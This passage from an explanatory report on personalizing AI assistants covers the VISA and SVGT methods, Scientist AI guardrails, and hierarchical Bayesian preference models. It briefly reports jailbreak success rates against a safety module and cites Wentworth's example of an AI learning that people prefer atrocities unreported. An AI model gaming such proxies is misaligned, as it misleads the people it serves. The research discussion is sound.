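where $v_{\text{orig}}$ holds the original answer's ten scores, $\Delta v$ is the shift, and the clip function cuts off anything beyond the ends of the scale. The personal part is therefore tiny, just ten numbers or a line of instructions, and the developer doesn't have to train anything for a new user.

The rewriter learns by trial and error. For each training example it generates eight versions, and each version $y$ earns a reward

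$$R(y) = \big[1 + \cos(v(y),\, v_{\text{target}})\big] + C(y_{\text{orig}},\, y)$$

where $v(y)$ holds the detector's scores for the new version. The bracketed term runs from 0 to 2 and measures whether the new version has the target values in the right proportions. (It ignores their strength, so a faint trace of the right mixture earns as much as a heavy dose.) The other term, $C$, measures whether the original and the new version entail each other. If the original entails the new version, the rewriter has added nothing. If the new version entails the original, the rewriter has left nothing out. Training then makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely.

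The researchers built 45,442 training examples from Community Alignment, whose raters had explained many of their choices. A language model used these explanations to score the responses on the ten values. The table compares the trained rewriter, a version of the small open model Qwen3-4B, with larger models that the researchers only prompted for the same task.

| Rewriter | Consistency with the original | Similarity to the target values |
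|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.234 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B after VISA's training | 0.873 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, simple prompt | 0.841 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.783 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simple prompt | 0.613 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.493 | 0.76 |

VISA's rewriter preserved the most meaning. Gemini 3 Pro came closer to the target values but changed far more of the content. In one example, GPT-4o adapted advice about prioritizing tasks and added remarks about collective well-being and sustainable practices that had no basis in the original.

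Training improved consistency far more than it improved the match with the target values. The comparison also leaves out the unedited original answer as a baseline. That answer would be perfectly consistent with itself, and it might match the target fairly well, because more than half of the value scores in the training data typically stay the same between the original and the target. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much the rewriter changes the values.

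Other results in the paper are weaker. In a more detailed comparison, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.760 for consistency instead of 0.873. The researchers also counted how often a rewrite came reasonably close to the target values while scoring above 0.3 for consistency, which is a low bar. After VISA's training, Llama-3.1-8B met both criteria 65% of the time, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, only 16%.

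A frozen model's knowledge goes out of date, and value drift can return when the developer updates it. The researchers tried to reduce this drift by using the rewriter on the training material itself. They sampled many sets of values, rewrote the material to match each set, briefly trained a copy of the model on each version, and searched for values that gave high accuracy in mathematics with little drift. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 52.2% to 57.7% with a drift of 0.077. The search reached only slightly lower accuracy, 57.6%, with a drift of 0.044.

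### Steering the model while it writes

In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) guide the frozen model as it writes, rather than rewriting a finished answer. They argue that a model's internal activity changes so much from word to word that any values represented there are fragile, and a hostile prompt can override them. Their Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT) keeps the values in a separate module.

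The module reads the frozen model's activity at one of its middle-to-late layers and compresses it into a vector $z$ of 128 or 256 numbers. A discriminator, trained on harmful and harmless text, then gives $z$ a risk score $D(z)$. When the score is positive, the module calculates a correction. With the default settings, this is

$$\Delta z = -D(z)\,\frac{\nabla D(z)}{\lVert \nabla D(z) \rVert^2}$$

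where $\nabla D(z)$ is the direction in which the risk rises fastest. The discriminator is a single linear layer, so this correction is the shortest step that would bring the score to zero. The module turns the correction into five to ten "bridge tokens", vectors that sit just after the user's prompt as if they were extra words. The frozen model takes them into account as it writes, and the module updates them after every five tokens (words or pieces of words).

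SVGT reduced the share of successful attacks on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B from 67% to 18.5% on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to make models produce harmful content. A written safety instruction reduced it to 37%, and fine-tuning on preferences to 25.5%. Four different AI judges gave similar results on a sample of 100 prompts, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single judge. Keeping the module separate also seems to help. Adding the correction directly to the model's internal activity, without bridge tokens, made the text less fluent and more harmful.

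Freezing the model's parameters did not guarantee that its answers would stay the same. With the safety module attached, accuracy fell from 55% to 53% on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 64% to 61% on 500 arithmetic problems, though drops that small could be partly due to chance. A sample conversation shows a clearer change. Asked whether IQ tests are meaningful, the original model answered that they are, within a limited scope, and that opinions differ. With the module attached, it answered that they are meaningful and gave reasons. The researchers present this as a gain in flexibility, but a module that had learned only to distinguish harmful from harmless text had changed the model's position on a partly factual question.

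SVGT has one scale, from harmless to harmful, and applies it to everyone. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could swap in modules for different cultures or individuals, but they haven't tested this, and they call for more research on how competing modules would behave together.

### World models without goals

A more ambitious proposal would remove goals from the knowledgeable system altogether. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't try to achieve anything in it. It would have two components. A world model would generate theories about what caused the available observations and estimate how likely each theory is. An inference machine would then use the theories to estimate the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$. In simplified form,

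$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid \text{data})$$

where $T$ ranges over the theories.

Unlike an ordinary language model, the Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence about the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training data that contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". A model trained to continue text learns that somebody might write this, but a user wants to know whether it is true. This distinction would be useful in a shared knowledge model, because its estimate of the chance that surgery works shouldn't depend on what people who resemble the user tend to write about surgery.

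Values come from outside the system. In one proposed use, the system would serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's planned action causes harm and blocks the action if the risk exceeds a level that people have chosen. This separates probabilities from value judgments, as expected utility theory does. An earlier paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), proposes a similar structure, in which a verifier uses a world model to check whether an AI meets a separately written specification of acceptable outcomes.

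Both proposals are about safety. They call for limits that protect everyone and don't include a way to learn what one user wants. A developer could presumably write a specification for each user, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can write even a general one because, they argue, it appears impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. Scientist AI was a research plan when they published it, so there are no results to compare with VISA's.

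It is also unclear how much the world model would contain about people. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the Scientist AI proposal doesn't explicitly define the model's scope, and argues that a guardrail has to forecast the social world as well as the physical one. A model of the social world would include what people care about. User B's hatred of missing work, for example, is one of B's values and also a fact that helps predict B's behaviour. The architecture can separate knowing about a value from acting on it, but it can't keep all information about values out of the shared world model.

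A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that an AI may not need a separate component for its knowledge. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, an algorithm can recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's behaviour and goals. The approximation improves as the agent becomes more capable or its goals more complex. But the theorem doesn't show that a developer can change the agent's goals without altering its world model.

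### New wording, same advice

A more basic problem with VISA as a personalization method is that its training discourages the rewriter from changing a recommendation. Users A and B need different recommendations, surgery for A and physiotherapy for B. Under VISA's explicit instructions, if the original answer recommends a certain stock, the rewriter must keep recommending it and may only present it as an ambitious choice for one user or a calculated one for another.

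The reward also favours keeping the frozen model's recommendation. Suppose that model recommends surgery and the rewriter is preparing B's version. With invented numbers, a version that still recommends surgery might have a value similarity of 0.6 and a consistency of 0.9, for a total reward of $1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5$. A version that switches to physiotherapy suits B's values better, with a similarity of 0.95, but its consistency is only 0.1 because it contradicts the original. Its total is $1.95 + 0.1 = 2.05$, so training favours the version that recommends surgery.

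This could be worse for B than no personalization, because the assistant would recommend the wrong treatment in the terms most likely to appeal to B.

A defender of VISA could reply that the frozen model shouldn't make a single recommendation. It could give the chances of a cure for both treatments and explain that surgery makes sense for people who don't much mind the pain and the weeks off work. The rewriter could then emphasize whichever part applies to the user without contradicting the frozen model's answer. This would work for a choice between two treatments, but a question with many options and several relevant values would need a very long answer. Ten general values are also a poor guide to specific trade-offs. For example, a high score on security doesn't show whether B would give up a month's work for a better chance of a cure.

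Alternatively, the developer could apply the consistency reward only to factual statements and leave the rewriter free to change the advice. This would require separating facts from advice in each answer, and a statement like "surgery is worth it" contains some of both. A module like SVGT's avoids this problem because it acts before the model has stated any facts or recommendations, but it therefore lacks the check on preserving facts that makes VISA attractive.

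### Disagreement about which values a text expresses

VISA trains its detector to imitate GPT-4o's ratings and rewards its rewriter based on the detector's output. This makes sense only if those ratings match what users would see in the text.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, found that people often disagree about which values a post expresses. They had 1,079 Americans rate social media posts on 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. Although everyone had completed a short training session and passed a test on what the values mean, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's even less,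 with an average correlation of 0.17.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement. Most posts express few of the 19 values, so a small difference in the ratings can change the ranking a lot. If two people each see one value in a post, but a different one, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. Epstein and colleagues therefore consider the correlations useful mainly for comparing methods.

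For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value helped to predict whether they saw it in a post, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement. If the same is true of an assistant's answers, a user who asks for more emphasis on achievement may get text that GPT-4o associates with achievement but the user doesn't.

One solution is to personalize the detector too. Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the posts that people agreed about most, which raised its correlation with individual raters to 0.29. Adjusting its predictions to each person, using their answers to 25 questions, raised the correlation to 0.33. The adjusted model agreed with individual raters more closely than other people did, but the personal part now has to describe how users interpret posts as well as what they want.

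The labels may also matter less in practice than in an experiment, because VISA's users can give instructions in their own words, look at the result and ask for something different. Human evaluators preferred VISA's rewrites to those of other models 57% of the time. But while users can see immediately that they dislike an answer's tone, they may never find out that a recommendation was wrong.

### What the user's values refer to

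Even a perfect detector would measure the values a text expresses, but users mostly care about what happens to them. An answer that recommends a dangerous plan can still score high on security because its wording about safety is reassuring.

In the 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that this gap is hard to close even in theory. People care about things they can only infer, such as other people's happiness. Wentworth calls these latent variables in a person's model of the world. People want the things themselves, not just the impression of having them. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People would rank a world low if they noticed mass graves in the news, so the AI might learn that they prefer atrocities to go unreported.

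The expected utility formula at the start of this report hides the difficulty, because its probabilities and utilities refer to the same list of states. Suppose instead that the shared part describes outcomes in its own terms, $z$, while the user's utilities apply to things as the user understands them. The assistant then has to calculate

$$EU_i(a) = \sum_z p(z \mid a)\, u_i\big(f_i(z)\big)$$

where $f_i$ translates the shared part's description into the user's. Neither the shared probabilities nor the personal utilities determine $f_i$.

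A patient may want a treatment that lets the body heal naturally. A medical model has variables for infection, scarring and recovery time, but not for naturalness. If the assistant takes "naturally" to mean without surgery, physiotherapy qualifies. If it takes the word to mean without any treatment, neither surgery nor physiotherapy does. Some values may refer to nothing, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. According to Wentworth, an AI that adopts the person's model of the world may make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

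*Bounded Alignment* (2025) questions whether a neutral world model is possible at all. It argues that an intelligent agent learns its world model in the context of its own drives and the actions open to it, so the model is not a passive store of answers. An agent with different drives would learn to notice different things. This is a position paper about agents that keep learning, so it applies less directly to a frozen model trained on the writing of millions of people. But even that model may have learned little about distinctions that matter only to a few users.

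Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. The concept of a tree, for example, picks out a real pattern that is useful for prediction, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognize it. Pain and weeks off work are probably like this too, and a fixed knowledge model with a separate value module could work well for them. A language model also has the advantage of learning from human writing, which is full of people explaining what they care about, so it can often guess what a patient means by "naturally". When it can't, it can ask, but the answer then has to go into the personal part along with the user's values.

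## Treating each person as a draw from a population

In the systems described so far, the developer chooses which parameters everyone shares and which belong to one user. Economists and marketing researchers, who have inferred tastes from choices for decades, use data to help make this division. They treat each person as a draw from a population and describe that person's values as a difference from the population's average. How large a difference they infer depends on how much the person has revealed and how much people differ from one another.

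### Full pooling, no pooling and partial pooling

Data about any one person are usually scarce. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, note that a household's supermarket records rarely contain more than 20 observations in a product category. An assistant has even less data about a new user.

Suppose a developer wants to know how much weight a new user puts on detailed answers, and has a few choices from that user and many from other people. Full pooling gives the user the population's average weight, as an ordinary reward model does. No pooling fits the weight only to the user's own choices. Partial pooling uses both the user's choices and other people's.

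Estimating each user's weights separately, with no pooling, can fail completely. If a user picks the more detailed response in each of five comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula keeps fitting better as the weight on detail grows, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. Rossi and Allenby describe the same problem with shoppers who never buy some of the available products. Even a finite estimate can be too noisy to use, as it was in Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model for users who had ranked fewer than 10 pairs.

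### The hierarchical choice model

Partial pooling requires a model of the population as well as of the individual. In the standard one, user $i$ chooses among several options, and option $j$ has a list of attributes $x_j$, such as price and travel time. The option's utility is $\beta_i \cdot x_j$ plus a random term, where $\beta_i$ holds the user's weights. If the random terms follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the probability that the user chooses option $j$ is

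$$P(j \mid \beta_i) = \frac{e^{\beta_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_l e^{\beta_i \cdot x_l}}$$

This is the logit model. With two options it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, with attributes in place of reward features and $\beta_i$ in place of $w_i$. The hierarchical model then adds a second level:

$$\beta_i \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of average weights, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each weight varies from person to person and which weights vary together. The shared part is $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and the personal part is $\beta_i - \mu$.

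A mixed logit, as economists call it, is a logit model whose weights vary across people. It can fit patterns that no single set of weights can. Suppose 90% of people have a weight of +1 on detail and 10% have a weight of −1. When one response scores 1 point higher than another on detail, a randomly chosen person prefers it with probability $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.27$, or about 0.68. When the difference is 5 points, the probability rises only to 0.89, because the 10% with negative weights almost always reject the more detailed response. A single weight of 0.78 would reproduce the first figure but predict 0.98 for the second.

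McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that some mixed logit model can match people's choice probabilities as closely as one likes, provided that people choose the option with the highest utility for them, utility varies smoothly with the characteristics of options and people, ties have zero probability, and some mild further conditions hold. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find that model, and McFadden and Train warn that the data may not determine its parameters. The proof also uses complicated functions of the attributes as inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover a plain weighted sum of a few recorded attributes. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, derived the exact condition under which models of this kind can approximate choice probabilities this closely, along with algorithms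 to measure the error when they can't.

McFadden and Train's framework also assumes a nearly clean split between what people share and what varies among them. The objective description of an option is the same for everyone, and people's tastes and perceptions affect only how they evaluate it. This is a premise of the mathematics, and fitting people's choices well doesn't confirm it.

### How far to move from the average

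A simplified case with one weight shows how partial pooling works. Suppose each answer from user $i$ is a number equal to the weight $\beta_i$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. (This $\sigma$ is unrelated to the function $\sigma$ in the Bradley–Terry formula.) The average of $n$ answers, $\bar y_i$, then has noise variance $\sigma^2/n$. Across the population, the weights have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$.

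If both the noise and the weights follow normal distributions, the most probable weight is the one that minimizes

$$\frac{(\bar y_i - \beta)^2}{\sigma^2/n} + \frac{(\beta - \mu)^2}{\tau^2}$$

The first term penalizes distance from the user's own answers and the second penalizes distance from the population. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\hat\beta_i = k\,\bar y_i + (1-k)\,\mu, \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

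The estimate is a weighted average of what the user's answers suggest and what is typical of the population. The smaller $k$ is, the more the estimate shrinks toward $\mu$.

In the population above, the mean weight is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$ and the variance is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Let the noise variance be 4 per answer, which is realistic: for a nearly indifferent user, a single choice between responses that differ by 1 on detail carries about that much information. User F is typical, with a true weight of 1, and gives four answers that average 1.6. Then $\sigma^2/n = 1$, so $k = 0.36/1.36 \approx 0.26$, and the estimate is

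$$0.265 \times 1.6 + 0.735 \times 0.8 \approx 1.01$$

F's own average was 0.6 too high and the population mean was 0.2 too low, but combining them gave an almost exact estimate. This took a little luck, since partial pooling doesn't usually come this close.

After four answers, nearly three quarters of F's estimate still comes from other people. The share from F's own answers, $k$, rises from 0.08 after one answer to about 0.5 after eleven and 0.9 after a hundred. It also depends on how much people differ. If everybody had the same weight, $\tau^2$ would be 0 and F's answers would not affect the estimate, which is full pooling. If people differed enormously, $k$ would be close to 1 from the start, which is almost no pooling. So a number stored in F's personal part at first mostly reflects the population and only gradually comes to reflect F.

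When each user has several weights, correlations across the population can also help estimate tastes that a user hasn't yet revealed. Suppose the weights on detail and on caveats each have variance 1 across people, with a correlation of 0.5. A user has answered questions only about detail, and those answers average 1 above the population mean, with a noise variance of 1. The estimate for detail rises by 0.5. The estimate for caveats also rises, by 0.25, because people who like detail tend to like caveats.

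### Why shrinkage lowers the total error

For a user whose true weight is $\beta_i$, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$k^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-k)^2(\mu - \beta_i)^2$$

A smaller $k$ reduces the first term, which comes from noise in the user's answers, but increases the second, which is a bias toward the average. The average of $(\mu - \beta_i)^2$ over the population is $\tau^2$, so the formula above gives the value of $k$ that minimizes the total. This argument doesn't require normal distributions, so it holds even for a population split into two camps.

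With four answers per user, the squared error in the example, averaged across people, is 1 without pooling, 0.36 with full pooling and 0.26 with partial pooling. Under partial pooling, the error is only 0.09 for users like F but much higher for users who dissent from the majority, because the rule pulls estimates of their weight, which is −1, toward 0.8.

A famous result in statistics shows that shrinkage can help even if the people don't come from a common population. The obvious way to estimate several unknown quantities, each measured once with noise, is to use the measurements themselves. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, showed that with three or more quantities, another estimator always has a lower expected total squared error. In 1961, James and Stein published a simple formula for one. If the $p$ measurements form a vector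 $X$ and each has a noise variance of 1, it multiplies them all by

$$1 - \frac{p-2}{\lVert X \rVert^2}$$

which usually shrinks them toward zero. The expected total error is then

$$p - (p-2)^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lVert X \rVert^2}\right]$$

The measurements have an expected total error of $p$, so the new estimator has a lower expected error whatever the true weights are. For ten users whose true weights are all zero, the expected error falls from 10 to 2. The gain is tiny if the weights are far from zero. If the true weights come from a normal population with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the multiplier equals $k$ on average.

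The guarantee covers the total error across all ten users. For any single user, some true weights make shrinkage less accurate than using that user's own measurement. A developer who reports average accuracy will see an improvement, even though the estimate for a user with unusual tastes may have become worse.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, recast the rule as empirical Bayes, which uses the data about individuals to estimate the population's distribution too. In the example, the users' own averages would have a variance of about 1.36. Subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves about 0.36 for $\tau^2$, so nobody has to guess in advance how much people differ. Efron and Morris used the approach to predict baseball players' batting averages and to estimate rates of disease.

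### Predicting individual customers' choices

Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, applied the full model to 361 people choosing an electricity supplier. Each faced 8 to 12 hypothetical choices among four suppliers, which differed in price, length of contract and how familiar the company was. The researchers set aside each person's last choice and used the others to estimate how tastes vary in the population. They then located each customer within that population using Bayes' rule,

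$$h(\beta \mid y_i) = \frac{P(y_i \mid \beta)\, g(\beta)}{P(y_i)}$$

where $g(\beta)$ is the population distribution, $P(y_i \mid \beta)$ is the probability that someone with weights $\beta$ would make customer $i$'s choices $y_i$, and $P(y_i)$ is the probability that a random member of the population would make them.

The customers differed a good deal. The average customer disliked long contracts, with a weight of −0.21 per year, but the first customer in the data liked them, with an estimated weight of 0.20. The average customer strongly preferred the local utility, at 2.23, while the third customer barely did, at 0.68. Some of these differences may come from beliefs rather than values. For example, a customer might want a long contract because they think prices are about to rise.

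Using a customer's earlier choices improved the model's prediction of the last one. The average probability it gave to the option the customer chose rose from 0.35, based on the population alone, to 0.50. The probability rose for 260 customers, by an average of 0.25, and fell for the other 101, by an average of 0.11.

Revelt and Train suggest several reasons for the failures, including bad luck, customers who chose erratically and a final choice that involved new trade-offs. They also note that the attributes they dropped for having no significant effect in the population as a whole may have mattered to some individuals. Barreto and colleagues give a similar explanation for why features trained on pooled choices are hard to personalize.

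In a simulation where they knew the true weights, Revelt and Train measured how quickly the estimates improve. The average error was 0.8 when they used only the population. It fell to 0.72 after one choice, about 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty. Each choice was among three options, so the error may fall slightly more slowly for an assistant that compares responses in pairs.

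### The shape of the population

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but Rossi and Allenby stress that it can distort estimates. It gives extreme weights very little probability, so when a user's answers point to one, the model treats most of the difference as noise. They consider this useful in many applications because it keeps a few odd answers from producing wild estimates. But if people fall into two groups, the assumption can pull the individual estimates so far toward the middle that they no longer show the groups.

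For user F, the shape of the distribution makes little difference. A model that used the fact that every weight is either +1 or −1 would estimate F's weight at 0.99, compared with 1.01 from the simple rule. F's answers are about 25 times as likely from someone at +1 as from someone at −1, and people at +1 are nine times as common, so the odds that F is at +1 are about 220 to 1.

Rossi and Allenby suggest replacing the single normal distribution with a mixture of several, each with its own centre and spread. With enough components, a mixture can approximate almost any population, including one with two camps. They prefer mixtures to the popular approach of dividing customers into a few types, because estimates based on types can't represent anyone more extreme than the types themselves. PAL's shared prototypes have the same limitation. But a mixture has more parameters to learn, so it needs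 data from more people.

### When inconsistency looks like a difference in taste

People also differ in how consistently they choose. Some read both responses carefully, while others click quickly or change their minds. To represent this, give each user a consistency $s_i$ and write the utility of option $j$ as

$$s_i\,(\beta_i \cdot x_j) + \text{random term}$$

The choices depend only on the product $s_i\beta_i$, so no number of choices can separate a person's consistency $s_i$ from their weights $\beta_i$. User D's weights are 1 on detail and 0.5 on warmth. Suppose user G has the same weights but is half as consistent. A model that ignores consistency will estimate G's weights as 0.5 and 0.25, as if G cared half as much as D about both.

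If the system uses these weights directly, G gets the right responses, because halving all of G's weights preserves the correct 2 to 1 ratio and doesn't change which response scores highest. But partial pooling can turn the mistake into bad advice. Suppose the population averages are 0.5 for detail and 1 for warmth, and the system moves both users' weights halfway toward them. D ends up with 0.75 for detail and 0.75 for warmth, and G with 0.5 and 0.625. The system now treats G as caring more about warmth than detail, though G has the same priorities as D and cares twice as much about detail.

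The one-weight formula has a related weakness if it uses the same $\sigma^2$ for everyone. If a careless user's noise variance is 16 instead of the assumed 4, $k$ should be 0.08 after four answers, but the formula would set it to 0.26, giving that user's answers about three times the weight they should have.

Economists often compare ratios of weights, such as how much a customer would pay for a shorter contract, because ratios don't depend on consistency. Revelt and Train did this by giving every customer the same weight on price, which makes the other weights easy to convert into money. But if customers differ in consistency, a careless one may appear willing to pay less for everything. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, from the marketing literature, lets both scale (consistency) and weights vary across people. One person's choices can't separate the two, so such a model has to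 rely on assumptions about how they vary.

### Starting points for AI systems

Some AI systems already use a form of partial pooling. For example, PReF's penalty on large weights amounts to assuming that people's weights are normally distributed around zero. This prevents infinite estimates, but zero is a poor guess if most people share a preference. After four answers in the 90/10 population, the best rule that shrinks toward zero has an average squared error of 0.5, which is almost twice the error of shrinking toward the true mean and also worse than giving everyone the average weight.

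*One Adapts to Any* learns a better starting point from data. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, scores responses with a weighted sum of shared features, and every user's weights start from a common set $w_0$. The system adapts to a user with a single step of gradient descent,

$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla L_i(w_0)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the user's few choices and $\alpha$ is the step size. During training, it takes this step using a tenth of each person's choices, measures the loss on the rest, and adjusts both $w_0$ and the features to reduce that loss. It therefore looks for a starting point from which one step is enough to suit most people.

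In the one-weight example, this is partial pooling under another name. The loss is $n(w - \bar y_i)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and one step from $w_0$ gives

$$w_i = k'\,\bar y_i + (1-k')\,w_0, \qquad k' = \frac{\alpha n}{\sigma^2}$$

The starting point serves as the population mean, and a small step keeps the user close to it. This correspondence is approximate in practice because the researchers used a more complex optimizer.

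The gains over a pooled model were small. On PRISM, the best version predicted 65.2% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for the pooled model. But that version used a newer pretrained reward model than most of the methods it was compared with, and with the older one it reached 64.9%. LoRe, for which Bose and colleagues had reported a ten-point advantage on PRISM, did slightly worse than the pooled model, at 63.1%. For summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 training examples per person, the version using the older reward model reached 69.0%, compared with 67.8% for the pooled model.

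Fitting each user's weights independently, without the common starting point, lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, slightly worse than not personalizing at all. With so few choices per person, personalization gave a small gain only with partial pooling.

Training also gives extra weight to the people whose choices the model predicts worst. This raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users from 37.2% to 37.9%, still well below chance. These figures exaggerate how badly the model serves those users. Each person took part in about six conversations, and the researchers kept half of them for testing, so some people are in the worst tenth because of bad luck.

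### Asking a language model about the population

Learning a starting point requires choices from earlier users, and a new product has none. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets the starting point from a language model instead. The model reads a description of the choice and, optionally, a few facts about the user, such as age and income. It estimates the user's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A formula converts these estimates into weights, which become the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Bayes' rule updates the distribution as the user makes real choices.

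Arcanjo and colleagues compared this with a hierarchical Bayes model, which estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from other people's choices. For each of seven sets of choices, they set aside 100 people, fitted the hierarchical model to the rest, usually several hundred, and tested each method on the 100. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly before it was given any of that person's choices.

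| Choices | Centred on zero | Language model, task only | Language model, task and user | Hierarchical model with user facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel between Swiss cities | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or gasoline car, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
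| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

The language model's guesses were far better than a distribution centred on zero, and data from real people were better still. Facts about the user improved accuracy for the two kinds of travel and for beer. In the other four cases, accuracy was slightly lower when these facts were included, but the drop was statistically significant only for credit cards. Most of the language model's contribution therefore came from general information about what people want from a car or a credit card, rather than information about the individual user.

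The researchers also calculated how many people a developer would have to survey before the hierarchical model outperformed the language model. On a measure that penalizes overconfident predictions as well as wrong ones, it took between about 6 and 40 people. On accuracy alone it took at most about six, except for beer, where it took about 65. The language model's main weakness was its estimate of the average weights, which even a small survey measures well. The language model's version also learned more slowly as users made more choices, because its fixed spread leaves out the correlations between tastes that $\Sigma$ records.

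Arcanjo and colleagues also tried having the language model set the spread by asking it for a plausible range for each trade-off. Its ranges were so narrow that the researchers had to widen them about sixteenfold before the system learned from choices as quickly as it did with the fixed spread. In the one-weight formula, such narrow ranges correspond to a $\tau^2$ that is much too small, so $k$ stays near zero and the user's choices have little effect.

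Giving the language model the user's past choices and asking it to predict the next one was never significantly more accurate than the explicit statistical model, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. However, the main experiments used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, and the researchers tried no larger model. A stronger model might do better at both tasks.

These surveys also suit the method because their attributes have names, and most can be valued in money. A language model can estimate what a commuter would pay to save an hour, but it can't do the same for an unlabelled reward feature that a network has learned. To apply the method to an assistant, the developer would first have to choose features that people can describe, as FaST does.

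## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from values

Pooling data across people improves estimates of a user's weights, but it assumes the weights describe what the user values. People also choose differently because they believe different things. Sceptics of the split between shared knowledge and individual values argue that ordinary preference data can't separate the effects of beliefs from those of values, however much a developer collects.

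### A third patient

Users A and B both accept that surgery has a 0.8 chance of a cure. User C has exactly A's values, 10 for a cure and 1 for the burden of surgery, but believes that surgery works only half the time. C agrees with the others about physiotherapy, so

$$EU_C(\text{surgery}) = 0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4, \qquad EU_C(\text{physiotherapy}) = 0.6 \times 10 = 6$$

B's totals are also 4 and 6, so B and C both choose physiotherapy. Asking again wouldn't distinguish them, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same probability of choosing surgery, $\sigma(4-6)$, or about 0.12.

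But the right advice for B and C differs. If the true chance that surgery works is 0.8, surgery is worth 7 to C and physiotherapy 6, while B is still better off with physiotherapy. (Whether an assistant should act on C's belief or its own is a further question.) A reward model that assumes everyone knows the true odds will estimate C's burden from surgery as 4. Any belief $p$ and burden $c$ with $10p - c = 4$ would produce the same choices, including those of someone who is certain that surgery works but dreads it, with a burden of 6.

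The mistake then affects other questions. Suppose C later asks about a different operation with a 0.9 chance of success, compared with 0.7 for tablets, and C accepts both numbers. With C's real burden of 1, the operation is worth 8 and the tablets 7. With the burden of 4 that the system learned, the operation is worth only 5, so the assistant recommends the tablets. This problem is therefore more serious than the non-uniqueness of reward features and weights, where the competing descriptions agree about every choice.

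### Why bets don't settle it

A developer could instead ask people to choose between bets. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility, with a definite probability for each event. Bets seem to reveal that probability. For example, the developer could offer B and C a choice between a bet that pays $100 if surgery works and one that pays $100 if a wheel with a 60% chance of winning wins. B should bet on the surgery and C on the wheel. By adjusting the wheel's odds until each person is indifferent, the developer would find B's probability of 0.8 and C's of 0.5.

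This works only if 100 dollars is worth the same to the user whether or not the surgery succeeds. Suppose a patient believes that surgery works half the time, but would value the money four times as much after a cure as after a failure. If the money is worth 1 after a failure, the bet on surgery is worth $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. A wheel that wins with probability $q$ is worth $q(0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1) = 2.5q$. The patient is indifferent when $q = 0.8$, just like someone who believes surgery works with probability 0.8 and values money equally in both cases.

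*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives the general formula. Take any probabilities $\pi(s)$ and utility $u(x)$ that fit a person's choices, pick any positive number $\gamma(s)$ for each state, and define

$$\hat u(x,s) = \frac{u(x)}{\gamma(s)}, \qquad \hat\pi(s) = \frac{\pi(s)\,\gamma(s)}{\sum_t \pi(t)\,\gamma(t)}$$

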